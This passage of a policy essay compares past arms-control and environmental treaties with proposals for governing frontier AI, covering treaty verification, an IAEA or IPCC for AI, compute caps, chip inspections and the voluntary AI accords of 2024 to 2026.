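A single year's fall is weak evidence of a lasting decline, but the case helps show which features of the climate problem matter. The benefits of cutting HFCs are as widely shared and distant as those of cutting CO2, so countries are equally tempted to leave the work to others. The US Senate still approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. The main difference is that a few companies make HFCs and already sell alternatives. Free-riding therefore looks like a smaller obstacle to cutting CO2 than cost and the number of producers, although the amendment also has trade penalties, which start in 2033.

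### Checking a treaty from the air

The Montreal Protocol has no inspectorate like the IAEA's. Governments report their own production, and scientists compare those reports with measurements of the air. After 2012, emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were higher than reported production could explain. Regional monitoring stations traced a large share of the excess to eastern China. Global emissions dropped to about 45,000 tonnes a year in 2019 and 2020, and WMO attributes about 60 percent of the drop, plus or minus 30 points, to eastern China.

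Atmospheric monitoring works for CFC-11 because the gas has no natural sources, so any extra must come from factories or old equipment. CO2 also comes from soils, forests and oceans, which makes a country's cheating much harder to detect in the air. The method has gaps even for industrial gases. The monitoring network couldn't locate all the extra CFC-11, and emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant, are as much as eight times larger than expected. Members discussed adding monitoring stations at their November 2026 meeting but couldn't agree on how to run them.

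### Kyoto and Paris

Kyoto and Paris are different designs for the same problem. Bodansky (2011), in *A Tale of Two Architectures*, calls Kyoto a top-down treaty because countries could choose how to cut emissions but could not each define their own obligation, as they do in a bottom-up treaty. The difference was smaller in practice than on paper, since no Kyoto target could exceed what a government was willing to accept.

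Paris has wider participation than Kyoto. Only 36 countries kept Kyoto targets to the end of the first period, while almost every country has a Paris pledge. According to the UNFCCC draft, 163 members had submitted new pledges by 9 November 2026, more than the two-thirds UNEP had counted for its report. Japan and Russia refused new Kyoto targets but have made Paris pledges.

The wider membership did not bring much deeper cuts. Barrett argues that a climate treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require large cuts, and that progress on one of these can undo progress on another. For example, after the United States rejected Kyoto, Canada and Japan made ratification conditional on more generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb. Barrett also expected widespread trouble with compliance. In 2005 Spain was 38 percentage points above its Kyoto target, Canada 31 and New Zealand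 25. He was right about Canada, but the rest eventually complied, helped by the recession that began in 2008 and by emissions units they bought abroad.

Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg took on both voluntary and binding emissions targets, so the two designs can be compared in the same countries. After a 1988 conference in Toronto called for cutting the world's CO2 emissions by 20 percent by 2005, each of the four pledged to make that cut itself, and none did. All four later took on binding Kyoto targets, but in 2005 their emissions were between 14 and 31 percentage points above them. The binding targets seem to have changed emissions little more than the voluntary ones had, although this is an early reading because the Kyoto period had not yet started. Missing the binding targets was expensive, since Austria, Denmark and Luxembourg all had to buy emissions units to cover their excess.

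Countries' behaviour also stayed much the same when the design changed.

| | Under Kyoto | Under Paris |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Cut emissions and met its target | Cutting emissions, close to its path for 2030 |
| Russia | Target far above its emissions | Likely to cut faster than it pledged |
| Canada | Far above its target, then withdrew | Likely to miss its pledge, still a member |
| United States | Signed but never ratified | Joined and left twice |

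Each country's effort in the table seems to depend mostly on its economy and politics at home. If the design were the main influence, moving from Kyoto's negotiated targets to the self-chosen ones under Paris should have changed some countries' effort. The clearest change is that Canada, which left Kyoto, has stayed in Paris, probably because missing a Paris pledge carries no penalty. Four countries chosen from nearly 200 can't settle the matter, and China has done far more under Paris than under Kyoto, which set no emissions target for it.

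The UNFCCC draft cites a fall in expected warming, from more than 4°C to about 2.6°C, as evidence that "the Paris Agreement is working." But that compares older projections with a new one that assumes every government keeps its promises. UNEP's estimates have also fallen since 2015, but solar panels became cheap and China's construction boom ended in the same years, which may explain part of the fall. Paris also built on Kyoto's system of inventories and reviews, so the two agreements had different starting points.

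### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. Its members, now 187 states, may not develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. The convention has no inspectors. Since 1987 members have had to file yearly reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks, and a support unit with a staff of three handles the paperwork.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but broke it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that its secret programme, Biopreparat, ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people. The programme stockpiled anthrax and smallpox and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. American officials suspected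 a leak but had no right to inspect the site. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, the programme's deputy head, defected to the United States in 1992.

Alibek's account also shows that inspections can help a state that is obeying the rules by convincing others that it is. He had believed that the United States had a secret programme of its own until December 1991, when he visited American sites on an exchange and found no weapons work.

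The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members and an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its inspectors visit chemical plants and have watched members destroy their declared stocks. By July 2023, eight states had destroyed all they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, more than half of it Russia's. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, which may begin 12 hours after notice. The accused state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's council can stop the inspection. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

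The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspections, also had serious breaches. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, handed over some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and went on using chemical weapons. The OPCW suspended its voting rights in 2021, but Russia blocked action in the UN Security Council. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. The OPCW confirmed the identity of the agent, which Russia had never declared. Inspectors who count declared stocks can miss a few kilograms in a laboratory, but they would have been less likely to miss a programme of 50,000 people.

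Wasil and colleagues conclude that the biological convention failed to detect the Soviet programme because it lacked robust verification. That is plausible, but the biological and chemical conventions also deal with different problems. A country needs tonnes of nerve agent to fight a war, and it makes them in large plants. A small culture of bacteria can grow into a weapon within days, using equipment that also makes vaccines. When Britain proposed the biological convention in 1968, it thought verification was not technically possible. The United States had less reason to insist on inspections because it had given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system, objecting that a country could still hide major weapons work at sites it had no duty to declare. It also worried about protecting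 its companies' secrets.

Inspectors also have a modest record of discovering secret programmes by themselves. Iran belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which provides for inspections, yet an exiled opposition group exposed its hidden nuclear sites in 2002. Inspectors could then visit the sites and report what they found, which nobody could do at Sverdlovsk. Their report led to UN sanctions and eventually to the 2015 nuclear deal.

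### The INF Treaty, inspected and uninspected

From 1988 to 1991, under Gorbachev, the Soviet Union obeyed the INF Treaty, which provided for inspections, while its Biopreparat program violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which did not. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. Inspectors from each side checked the other's declared numbers at the start, watched the missiles being cut up or blown up, and could make 20 short-notice visits a year, later 15 and then 10. American inspectors were also stationed at the gate of a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors at one in Utah.

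This comparison holds the country, the period and the leadership constant, which is unusual. Inspections are an obvious explanation for the difference, but Gorbachev also wanted the missiles gone, and missiles are harder to hide than bacteria. Even under the inspected treaty, some missiles went unreported until 1990, when East Germany disclosed that it held Soviet missiles of a banned type. Moscow had transferred them before the treaty was signed and had not mentioned them.

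The INF Treaty's inspections ended in May 2001, as the text provided, but its missile ban had no end date. According to the United States, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile in 2008. In 2018 American officials said Russia had fired the missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then over a short distance from a mobile launcher. They said the tests together produced a ground-launched missile that could fly farther than 500 kilometres. Russia said the missile's range was below that limit and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Romania. The United States made its accusation public in 2014, left the treaty in August 2019 and tested a ground-launched missile of its own sixteen days later.

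Although inspections ended before the INF Treaty collapsed, continuing them might not have saved it. Inspectors had visited only sites linked to the old missiles, so Russia could have tested a new one elsewhere. American intelligence detected the tests without inspectors but couldn't prove the violation to Russia's satisfaction, or to that of doubtful allies. An agreed right to examine the missile might have helped with that. Both countries had also lost interest in the ban, and China, which never joined, had built hundreds of missiles in the forbidden range.

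While Russia was violating the INF Treaty, it was complying with New START under the same president. New START had inspectors and the INF Treaty no longer did, which supports the explanation that treaty design affected compliance. But New START also limited weapons that Russia could not afford to expand much, whereas the INF Treaty banned one that Russia wanted, so the difference could instead come from the problem each treaty addressed. The timing fits both explanations equally well.

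### New START before and after the break

New START comes closest to an experiment in which the design stayed the same. Between 2011 and 2023, its text and its two parties did not change, but relations between the parties did. Those relations count as part of the problem because no negotiator could choose them.

New START survived its first shock, when Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014 and the United States imposed sanctions. Inspections continued, and by 2023 the two sides had carried out 328 of them. Disputes went to a joint commission, whose decisions needed the consent of both sides. This design may have helped the treaty survive, because routine data exchanges and visits gave both militaries information they would lose by stopping.

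New START's inspections did not survive the war in Ukraine. The pandemic had halted them in 2020, so Russia could refuse to restart them instead of openly ending them. In August 2022 Russia argued that sanctions, visa rules and closed airspace made it hard for its own inspectors to reach the United States. The treaty's consultative commission had not met since October 2021. In January 2023 the US government formally found Russia in violation for the first time since the treaty took effect, and Putin suspended participation the next month. In June the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors.

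The inspections depended on flights, visas and willing hosts, and the treaty's strongest penalty was ending the whole arrangement. Once Russia decided that the access mattered less than the protest, the treaty gave no way to compel it to open its bases. The ceilings roughly held until the treaty expired, but inspection did not keep the numbers down in the last years, because nobody had visited a Russian base for nearly six years.

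### The comparisons side by side

| Comparison | What differed | What resulted | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol and Kyoto | Producers, cost of substitutes and American payoffs, but also trade penalties and payments | Ozone-depleting chemicals almost gone; greenhouse gas emissions higher | Problem, moderately |
| Controlled and exempt uses under Montreal | The rules, and perhaps how easily users could switch | Controlled uses phased out; exempt use up 163% | Design, fairly strongly |
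| HFCs and CO2 | Rules, number of producers and cost of substitutes | HFCs fell in 2024; fossil CO2 still rising in 2025 | Design and problem together |
| Kyoto and Paris | Negotiated or self-chosen targets, 18 years apart | Far more members under Paris; similar effort by several large emitters | Design for membership; problem, weakly, for emissions |
| Biological and chemical weapons conventions | Inspections, and how easy the weapons are to hide | A vast programme stayed secret; declared chemical stocks destroyed, with smaller breaches | Design, moderately |
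| Biological convention and INF Treaty, Soviet Union, 1988–1991 | Inspections, ease of hiding, and Gorbachev's wish to keep the treaty | One broken, the other largely kept | Design, weakly to moderately |
| INF Treaty and New START, Russia, 2011–2019 | Whether inspections continued, and whether Russia wanted the banned weapon | Russia broke the first, by the American account, and kept the second | Neither clearly |
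| New START before and after 2022 | Relations between the parties | Inspections ended; the ceilings roughly held | Problem, strongly, for inspections |

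## Which causes of success and failure AI shares

In most of the comparisons, rules made a clear difference only where the problem already favoured restraint. Whether either regime could be a model for AI therefore depends on which of those favourable conditions AI shares. People who write about AI have mostly argued about the broader question of how far it resembles nuclear technology or climate change as a whole.

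### What researchers take from the nuclear record

Hatz sorts the 43 works in her review by the problem they address. Some study the first years of the nuclear age, when scientists knew a bomb was possible but governments had not agreed on how to control it. Others apply ideas about deterrence and arms races to the United States and China. Many propose international institutions, most often a version of the IAEA. The newest works use nuclear power station regulation as a guide for domestic AI rules.

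Critics of the comparison usually point out that AI is software, that private companies build it, that it has uses throughout the economy, and that it changes quickly. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks researchers can learn even from a precedent that would fail for AI. One example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal for an international body to control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will reject any AI proposal that locks in one country's advantage. Ord notes that secrets from the wartime bomb project reached the Soviet Union despite extraordinary security. From this he argues that AI developers can't put off safety research until just before they build a powerful system, because their rivals will be close behind.

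Such lessons hold only if the explanation behind them is right. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study is also in the review, blame the Baruch Plan's failure on Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. If the Cold War was the main cause, a fairer plan would have failed too, and the lesson for AI would be more about relations between the powers than about the terms offered. There was only one Baruch Plan, so historians cannot test these explanations against a second case.

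Vermeer, who works at the American research institute RAND, compares nuclear technology with three others. His table lists features that affect how easily governments can control each one.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering (1975) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to compete | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
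| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The American government restricted exports of encryption software but could not stop people from copying it. Vermeer expects similar trouble with any AI rule that depends on controlling software or trained models. Early efforts to govern genetic engineering were more successful. Biologists around the world paused certain experiments until a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules. They were a relatively small group discussing a narrow set of technical risks. When a 2023 open letter called for a pause in training the largest AI models, developers ignored it, including many who had signed it.

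Vermeer would choose a model according to how AI develops. If it posed little danger, he would leave it to voluntary standards bodies like those that run the Internet. If it were dangerous but cheap to build, he would look to the scientific academies and similar bodies that guided genetic engineering. He reserves the nuclear model for AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor. Today's AI fits both of the last two descriptions. Training the most capable models is very expensive, but anyone can download slightly older ones, and Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb* that users can remove the safeguards easily and cheaply. An agreement on large data centres could govern the training of new models but not the copies already in circulation.

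### The argument over an IAEA for AI

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) credit the IAEA with extraordinary success but think that success depended on the physics of the bomb. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of either. AI is software with many uses, which makes it hard to contain, especially when developers release models openly. They also argue that people feared nuclear war for good reason after Hiroshima, whereas in 2023 there was no hard scientific evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe on that scale.

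In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) defends the nuclear model. He proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards and check that members follow them. Under a companion agreement, members would sell the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. Similarly, NPT members may export nuclear material and processing equipment only to countries that accept IAEA safeguards.

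Belfield answers that although a trained model may be intangible, training one takes huge amounts of equipment and electricity. The supply of that equipment is also more concentrated than the supply of nuclear technology. Each item on the international control list for nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. The most advanced AI chips make up about one in 400,000 of all chips, so controls on them would not affect most computing. He expects government institutes to supply the missing evidence of danger by testing new models.

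Belfield's argument is stronger on training, but it depends on progress continuing to require more computing power. He concedes that his proposals lose much of their appeal if better methods can replace chips, or if developers can spread training over many smaller sites. Afina and Lewis are more convincing about what happens after training, because counting chips doesn't let inspectors recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

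Belfield also doubts that China would join at the start, given its rivalry with the United States, its objections to American controls on chip exports, and Western fears of Chinese spying. Nuclear arms control was valuable because rivals accepted limits on each other, and without China the agency would lack this. It would be more like the group of supplier countries that restricts sales of nuclear equipment. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by mostly Chinese experts with a co-leader from Cambridge, calls export controls zero-sum, says they have not stopped AI from spreading, and proposes a framework centred on the UN. Belfield replies that his agreement would at least give China a way to regain access to chips. That would improve China's position, but China would have to accept rules its rivals had written, and the Soviet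 Union refused the Baruch Plan for much the same reason.

Klyman and Piliero would focus on what governments do with AI. In 2015 neither the United States nor China could stop the other from building hacking tools, but both pledged not to use them to steal intellectual property. A Cold War agreement on incidents at sea required each superpower to warn the other of dangerous manoeuvres, and Klyman and Piliero suggest similar notices before large training runs. Such promises are quick to make and need no inspectors. Like the nuclear pledges of 1991, they would probably last only as long as both governments wanted the result.

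### The argument over an IPCC for AI

Afina and Lewis wanted an AI agency inspired by the IPCC to collect evidence for governments to use in their talks. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to borrow from the IPCC's procedures. The IPCC chooses authors for their expertise and to cover a range of countries and disciplines. These authors settle disagreements by discussion rather than by vote. If they still disagree, they describe their uncertainty in fixed terms tied to probabilities, so readers can tell how firm each finding is.

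Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, doubt that one body could do all the work of assessing those risks. Governments accept findings more readily when they helped write them, but their involvement slows the work and can weaken the conclusions. Much of the newest evidence on AI also belongs to companies or appears outside peer-reviewed journals. Pouget and colleagues therefore recommend two reports: a broad UN report every few years, with governments as closely involved as they are in the IPCC, and a yearly report by independent scientists on the risks of the most advanced systems.

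RealClimate (2023), a blog by climate scientists, complains that CO2 has kept rising despite the panel's reports and wants the reports written more plainly. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, treats the climate conferences as a warning for the AI summits. It took 21 annual conferences to reach the Paris Agreement, which he considers a meagre result. He also writes that many countries fell short of their Kyoto targets, but this is misleading. All 36 countries that remained bound by their targets complied, nine of them by buying emissions units.

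The panel's job was never to cut emissions, though. Pouget and colleagues claim only that shared scientific understanding was a precondition for progress on problems such as climate change, and they say it does not guarantee cooperation. Persuasion's *COP Can't Cope With Climate Risks* gives another reason not to apply the emissions record to AI, which is that governments do not set emissions directly, any more than they set economic growth. Only a few companies train the leading AI models, so a government that believed AI posed a danger could act on it far more directly.

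Perlo's best argument is that binding limits take a long time to agree on. Governments began negotiating binding climate targets in 1995, before the scientific consensus was strong, and still took decades to get as far as they have. He wants them to draft binding limits on AI now, so that a text is ready if the danger becomes clear. A scientific panel wouldn't prevent this drafting, but it could give reluctant governments an excuse to wait for the next report.

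*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes copying the EU's carbon market. Governments would cap the computing power used for AI and sell permits to use it. The permits would be weighted by risk, so developers would gain from making their systems safer and having outsiders test them. The carbon market reduced emissions, but a tonne of CO2 does the same damage whoever emits it, while the same amount of computing power can produce a harmless model or a dangerous one. Setting the risk weights would therefore require judging particular models, which counting computing power is supposed to avoid.

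### Who would have to agree, and what they could check

Frontier AI is closer to missiles and CFCs than to CO2, because few actors produce it. START I began with two governments, and about twenty companies made most of the world's CFCs, but almost everyone emits CO2. Belfield estimated in 2024 that international rules for AI could focus on the five to ten biggest companies. Klyman and Piliero estimated that the United States and China together account for more than two-thirds of the computing power needed for advanced AI. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of those of China, the next closest country. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that AI involves more diverse actors than climate change, which may be true of the people who use and adapt AI but not of the companies that could train a leading model. The similarity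 to the nuclear and ozone cases is fairly certain for now, but it may not last, because a seven-month gap means that other developers will soon be able to do what only the leaders can do today.

The superpowers gave up little by scrapping thousands of warheads because they no longer had a use for them, but AI developers have no comparable surplus. Belfield describes the most advanced chips as scarce. Klyman and Piliero note that the advantages of AI do not plateau, unlike those of nuclear weapons. A country with 20,000 warheads gains little from another thousand, while one that doubles its computing power can train better models or run more of them. Finke assumes that unrestricted AI would bring a substantial, lasting rise in economic growth, part of which would be lost under a limit. In this respect AI resembles the climate case, where restraint costs money from the start. There may be small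 exceptions. The 1963 test ban covered tests that the United States could do without, and governments might similarly renounce uses of AI that they do not value much.

A rival could hardly overlook a very large AI data centre. Belfield expected that a leading training run might need five gigawatts of electricity by 2030, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. It is much harder to see what the machines are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. AI also has no equivalent of enriching uranium to bomb grade, which separates weapons work from power generation. Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, thinks verification would be manageable if it focused on chips. But better training methods would weaken any limit based on chips, and Finke notes that AI would keep improving under a cap on computing power. If researchers halved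 the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after five years developers who obeyed a fixed cap could build models that would have needed 32 times the cap at the start. A secret project could also match the first year's best models with one thirty-second of the chips. AI therefore resembles nuclear weapons in how easily rivals could detect the building of data centres (fair confidence), and biological weapons in how hard it is to check what people use them for.

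Inspectors have to find out whether a rival is cheating without learning much else, and Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that this is often impossible. AI data centres hold trade secrets and may hold military ones. Belfield describes checks that would reveal little. An inspector could send a chip a coded challenge, and its answer would show whether the chip was busy but not what it was computing. Inspectors could also examine chips at random to make sure that nobody had disabled the monitoring. If the operator has altered a share *f* of the chips and inspectors examine *n* of them, the chance that they find at least one altered chip is

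1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Inspectors who examined 300 randomly chosen chips would have a 95 percent chance of catching an operator who had altered 1 percent of its chips, but only a 26 percent chance if the operator had altered 0.1 percent. Random checks also cover only the sites that a country declares. Belfield wants pilot projects first, and notes that American drug companies lobbied against inspections for biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. AI inspections could prove as workable as those under the INF Treaty or as unacceptable as those proposed for biological weapons. The evidence is less informative on this condition than on the other seven.

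### What restraint would cost, and who thinks it necessary

*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the availability of alternative technologies among the reasons the Montreal Protocol succeeded. For AI, the alternative would be a system that does the same work without the danger, and nobody can yet promise one. In July 2026 Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that science currently cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (United Nations, 2026). AI today is therefore like energy in 1997, when coal had no cheap replacement. Rules or subsidies might speed up the development of safer AI, since DuPont resumed its search for CFC substitutes once it expected regulation, and Germany's guaranteed prices helped make solar panels cheap. The similarity to the climate case is therefore fairly certain for now but may not last through the next decade.

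A limit on AI would most hurt a few powerful companies, chiefly AI developers and the firms that sell them chips. There were about as few CFC makers, but DuPont could sell the replacement for the CFCs it gave up. A developer barred from training a larger model would be more like an oil company told to leave its oil in the ground. Finke expects companies to spend heavily on meeting whatever condition would end a limit, whether or not the danger had passed. Governments may not resist them, since Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* observes that most states worry more about regulating AI too much than too little. But Finke thinks the American and British public would plausibly support limits. Companies' resistance would also depend on the rule. Belfield thinks compliance would cost only a small fraction of the cost of developing a leading model, so companies might accept testing and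 still fight a cap. AI resembles the climate case here, though confidence in that is moderate for caps and much lower for tests.

Fear of nuclear war rested on Hiroshima and on crises that leaders had lived through. Finke cites President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war, and argues that such beliefs led governments to accept IAEA inspections. AI has had no comparable event. In 2023 leading figures in AI from the United States and China signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war, but governments have wavered. Bommasani contrasts Vice President Kamala Harris, who spoke of threats to humanity at the 2023 summit, with her successor, JD Vance, who told the 2025 summit that he had come to talk about opportunity. In this respect AI most resembles climate change in the early 1990s,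 when scientists were warning and governments only partly agreed. This judgment is less certain than most because one accident could overturn it. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) argues that lasting regimes more often follow failures than foresight. For example, the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new rules for banks.

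AI differs from all the earlier cases in its pace, and this is the surest of the eight judgments. The earlier regimes had years to develop. The IAEA opened in 1957 and did not agree on its standard inspection arrangements until the early 1970s, and thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol. AI allows far less time, since China is only about seven months behind the United States and the fastest builder finished a leading data centre in about four months, according to Finke. He recommends that a country leaving an AI agreement give four months' notice, so that the others have time to stay ahead if an outsider starts to build. Limits on AI would also go out of date much faster than limits on weapons. A missile that inspectors counted in 1991 could still be in service in 2001, while a chip can fall behind within a few years or even months. This would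 help Belfield's scheme, because countries that lost access to new chips could not rely on stockpiles for long.

### The first agreements on AI

The sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish their risk thresholds, and what they would do on reaching them, by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Most, but not all, did. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published such policies in 2023, so the summit did not prompt theirs. The pledge did give outsiders a written standard for each company. Belfield suggests using it to check, for example, whether a company's security was at the level its policy requires for a given model. But every company wrote its own standard, so, as with pledges under the Paris climate agreement, meeting it is weak evidence of how careful the company is.

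Governments had said in Seoul that they would work on shared risk thresholds in time for the Paris summit, but the summit focused on other things. The United States and Britain did not sign its declaration. According to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, the organisers relegated the International AI Safety Report to a side event. The report is a scientific assessment meant as AI's counterpart to the IPCC reports.

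The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It had no deadlines until a meeting on 3 December. Each company now has until 31 December to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is no penalty for missing them.

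No deadline has passed yet, so it is too early to judge compliance. Even if all six companies hire auditors by the end of the year, they might have done so without the accord. Better evidence of its effect would be an auditor's findings delaying a release or changing how a company tests its models. The companies also choose their own auditors, whereas New START's inspectors worked for the other side. Auditors chosen this way may be enough to reassure the American government but would hardly reassure China, which has no company in the accord. The White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it does, the accord could become the domestic basis on which Belfield would build an international agency.

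Six governments, including those of France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the call, like Kyoto's targets, leaves out the two countries whose restraint would matter most. In its first month it has produced no record to judge. Shared alerts could still be useful without those two countries, because companies could learn from one another's accidents.

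The UN's scientific panel on AI has got further. It issued a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and presented it to governments in Geneva later that month. Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel resembles the IPCC in purpose but not in procedure.

| | IPCC | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main reports | Every five to seven years | Every year, with shorter briefs in between |
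| Who sets the procedures | All member governments | The panel's own co-chairs and vice-chairs |
| Role of governments in the text | They review drafts and approve the summary line by line | No set role |
| Members | Separate teams of authors for each assessment | 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity |

This design should protect the AI panel from disputes like the one over the IPCC's timetable, but it also makes the panel's findings easier to ignore, since no government has approved them. Oweke, who represented a group of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, says the group wanted governments to have more influence over the panel, while richer countries opposed this. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* criticizes both the report and the panel's founding documents for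 not explaining how the panel will stay independent of industry or of the governments that appointed its members.

So far the panel has had more effect on the information available to governments than on their actions. Its preliminary report acknowledges that policymakers need evidence to govern AI but may not have clear evidence until it is too late to act. Publishing every year partly addresses this problem, but a yearly report is still slow for a field in which the leading country is only about seven months ahead. The first full report is due in 2027. The IPCC's first assessment could inform talks on a climate convention, but no comparable negotiation on AI is under way.
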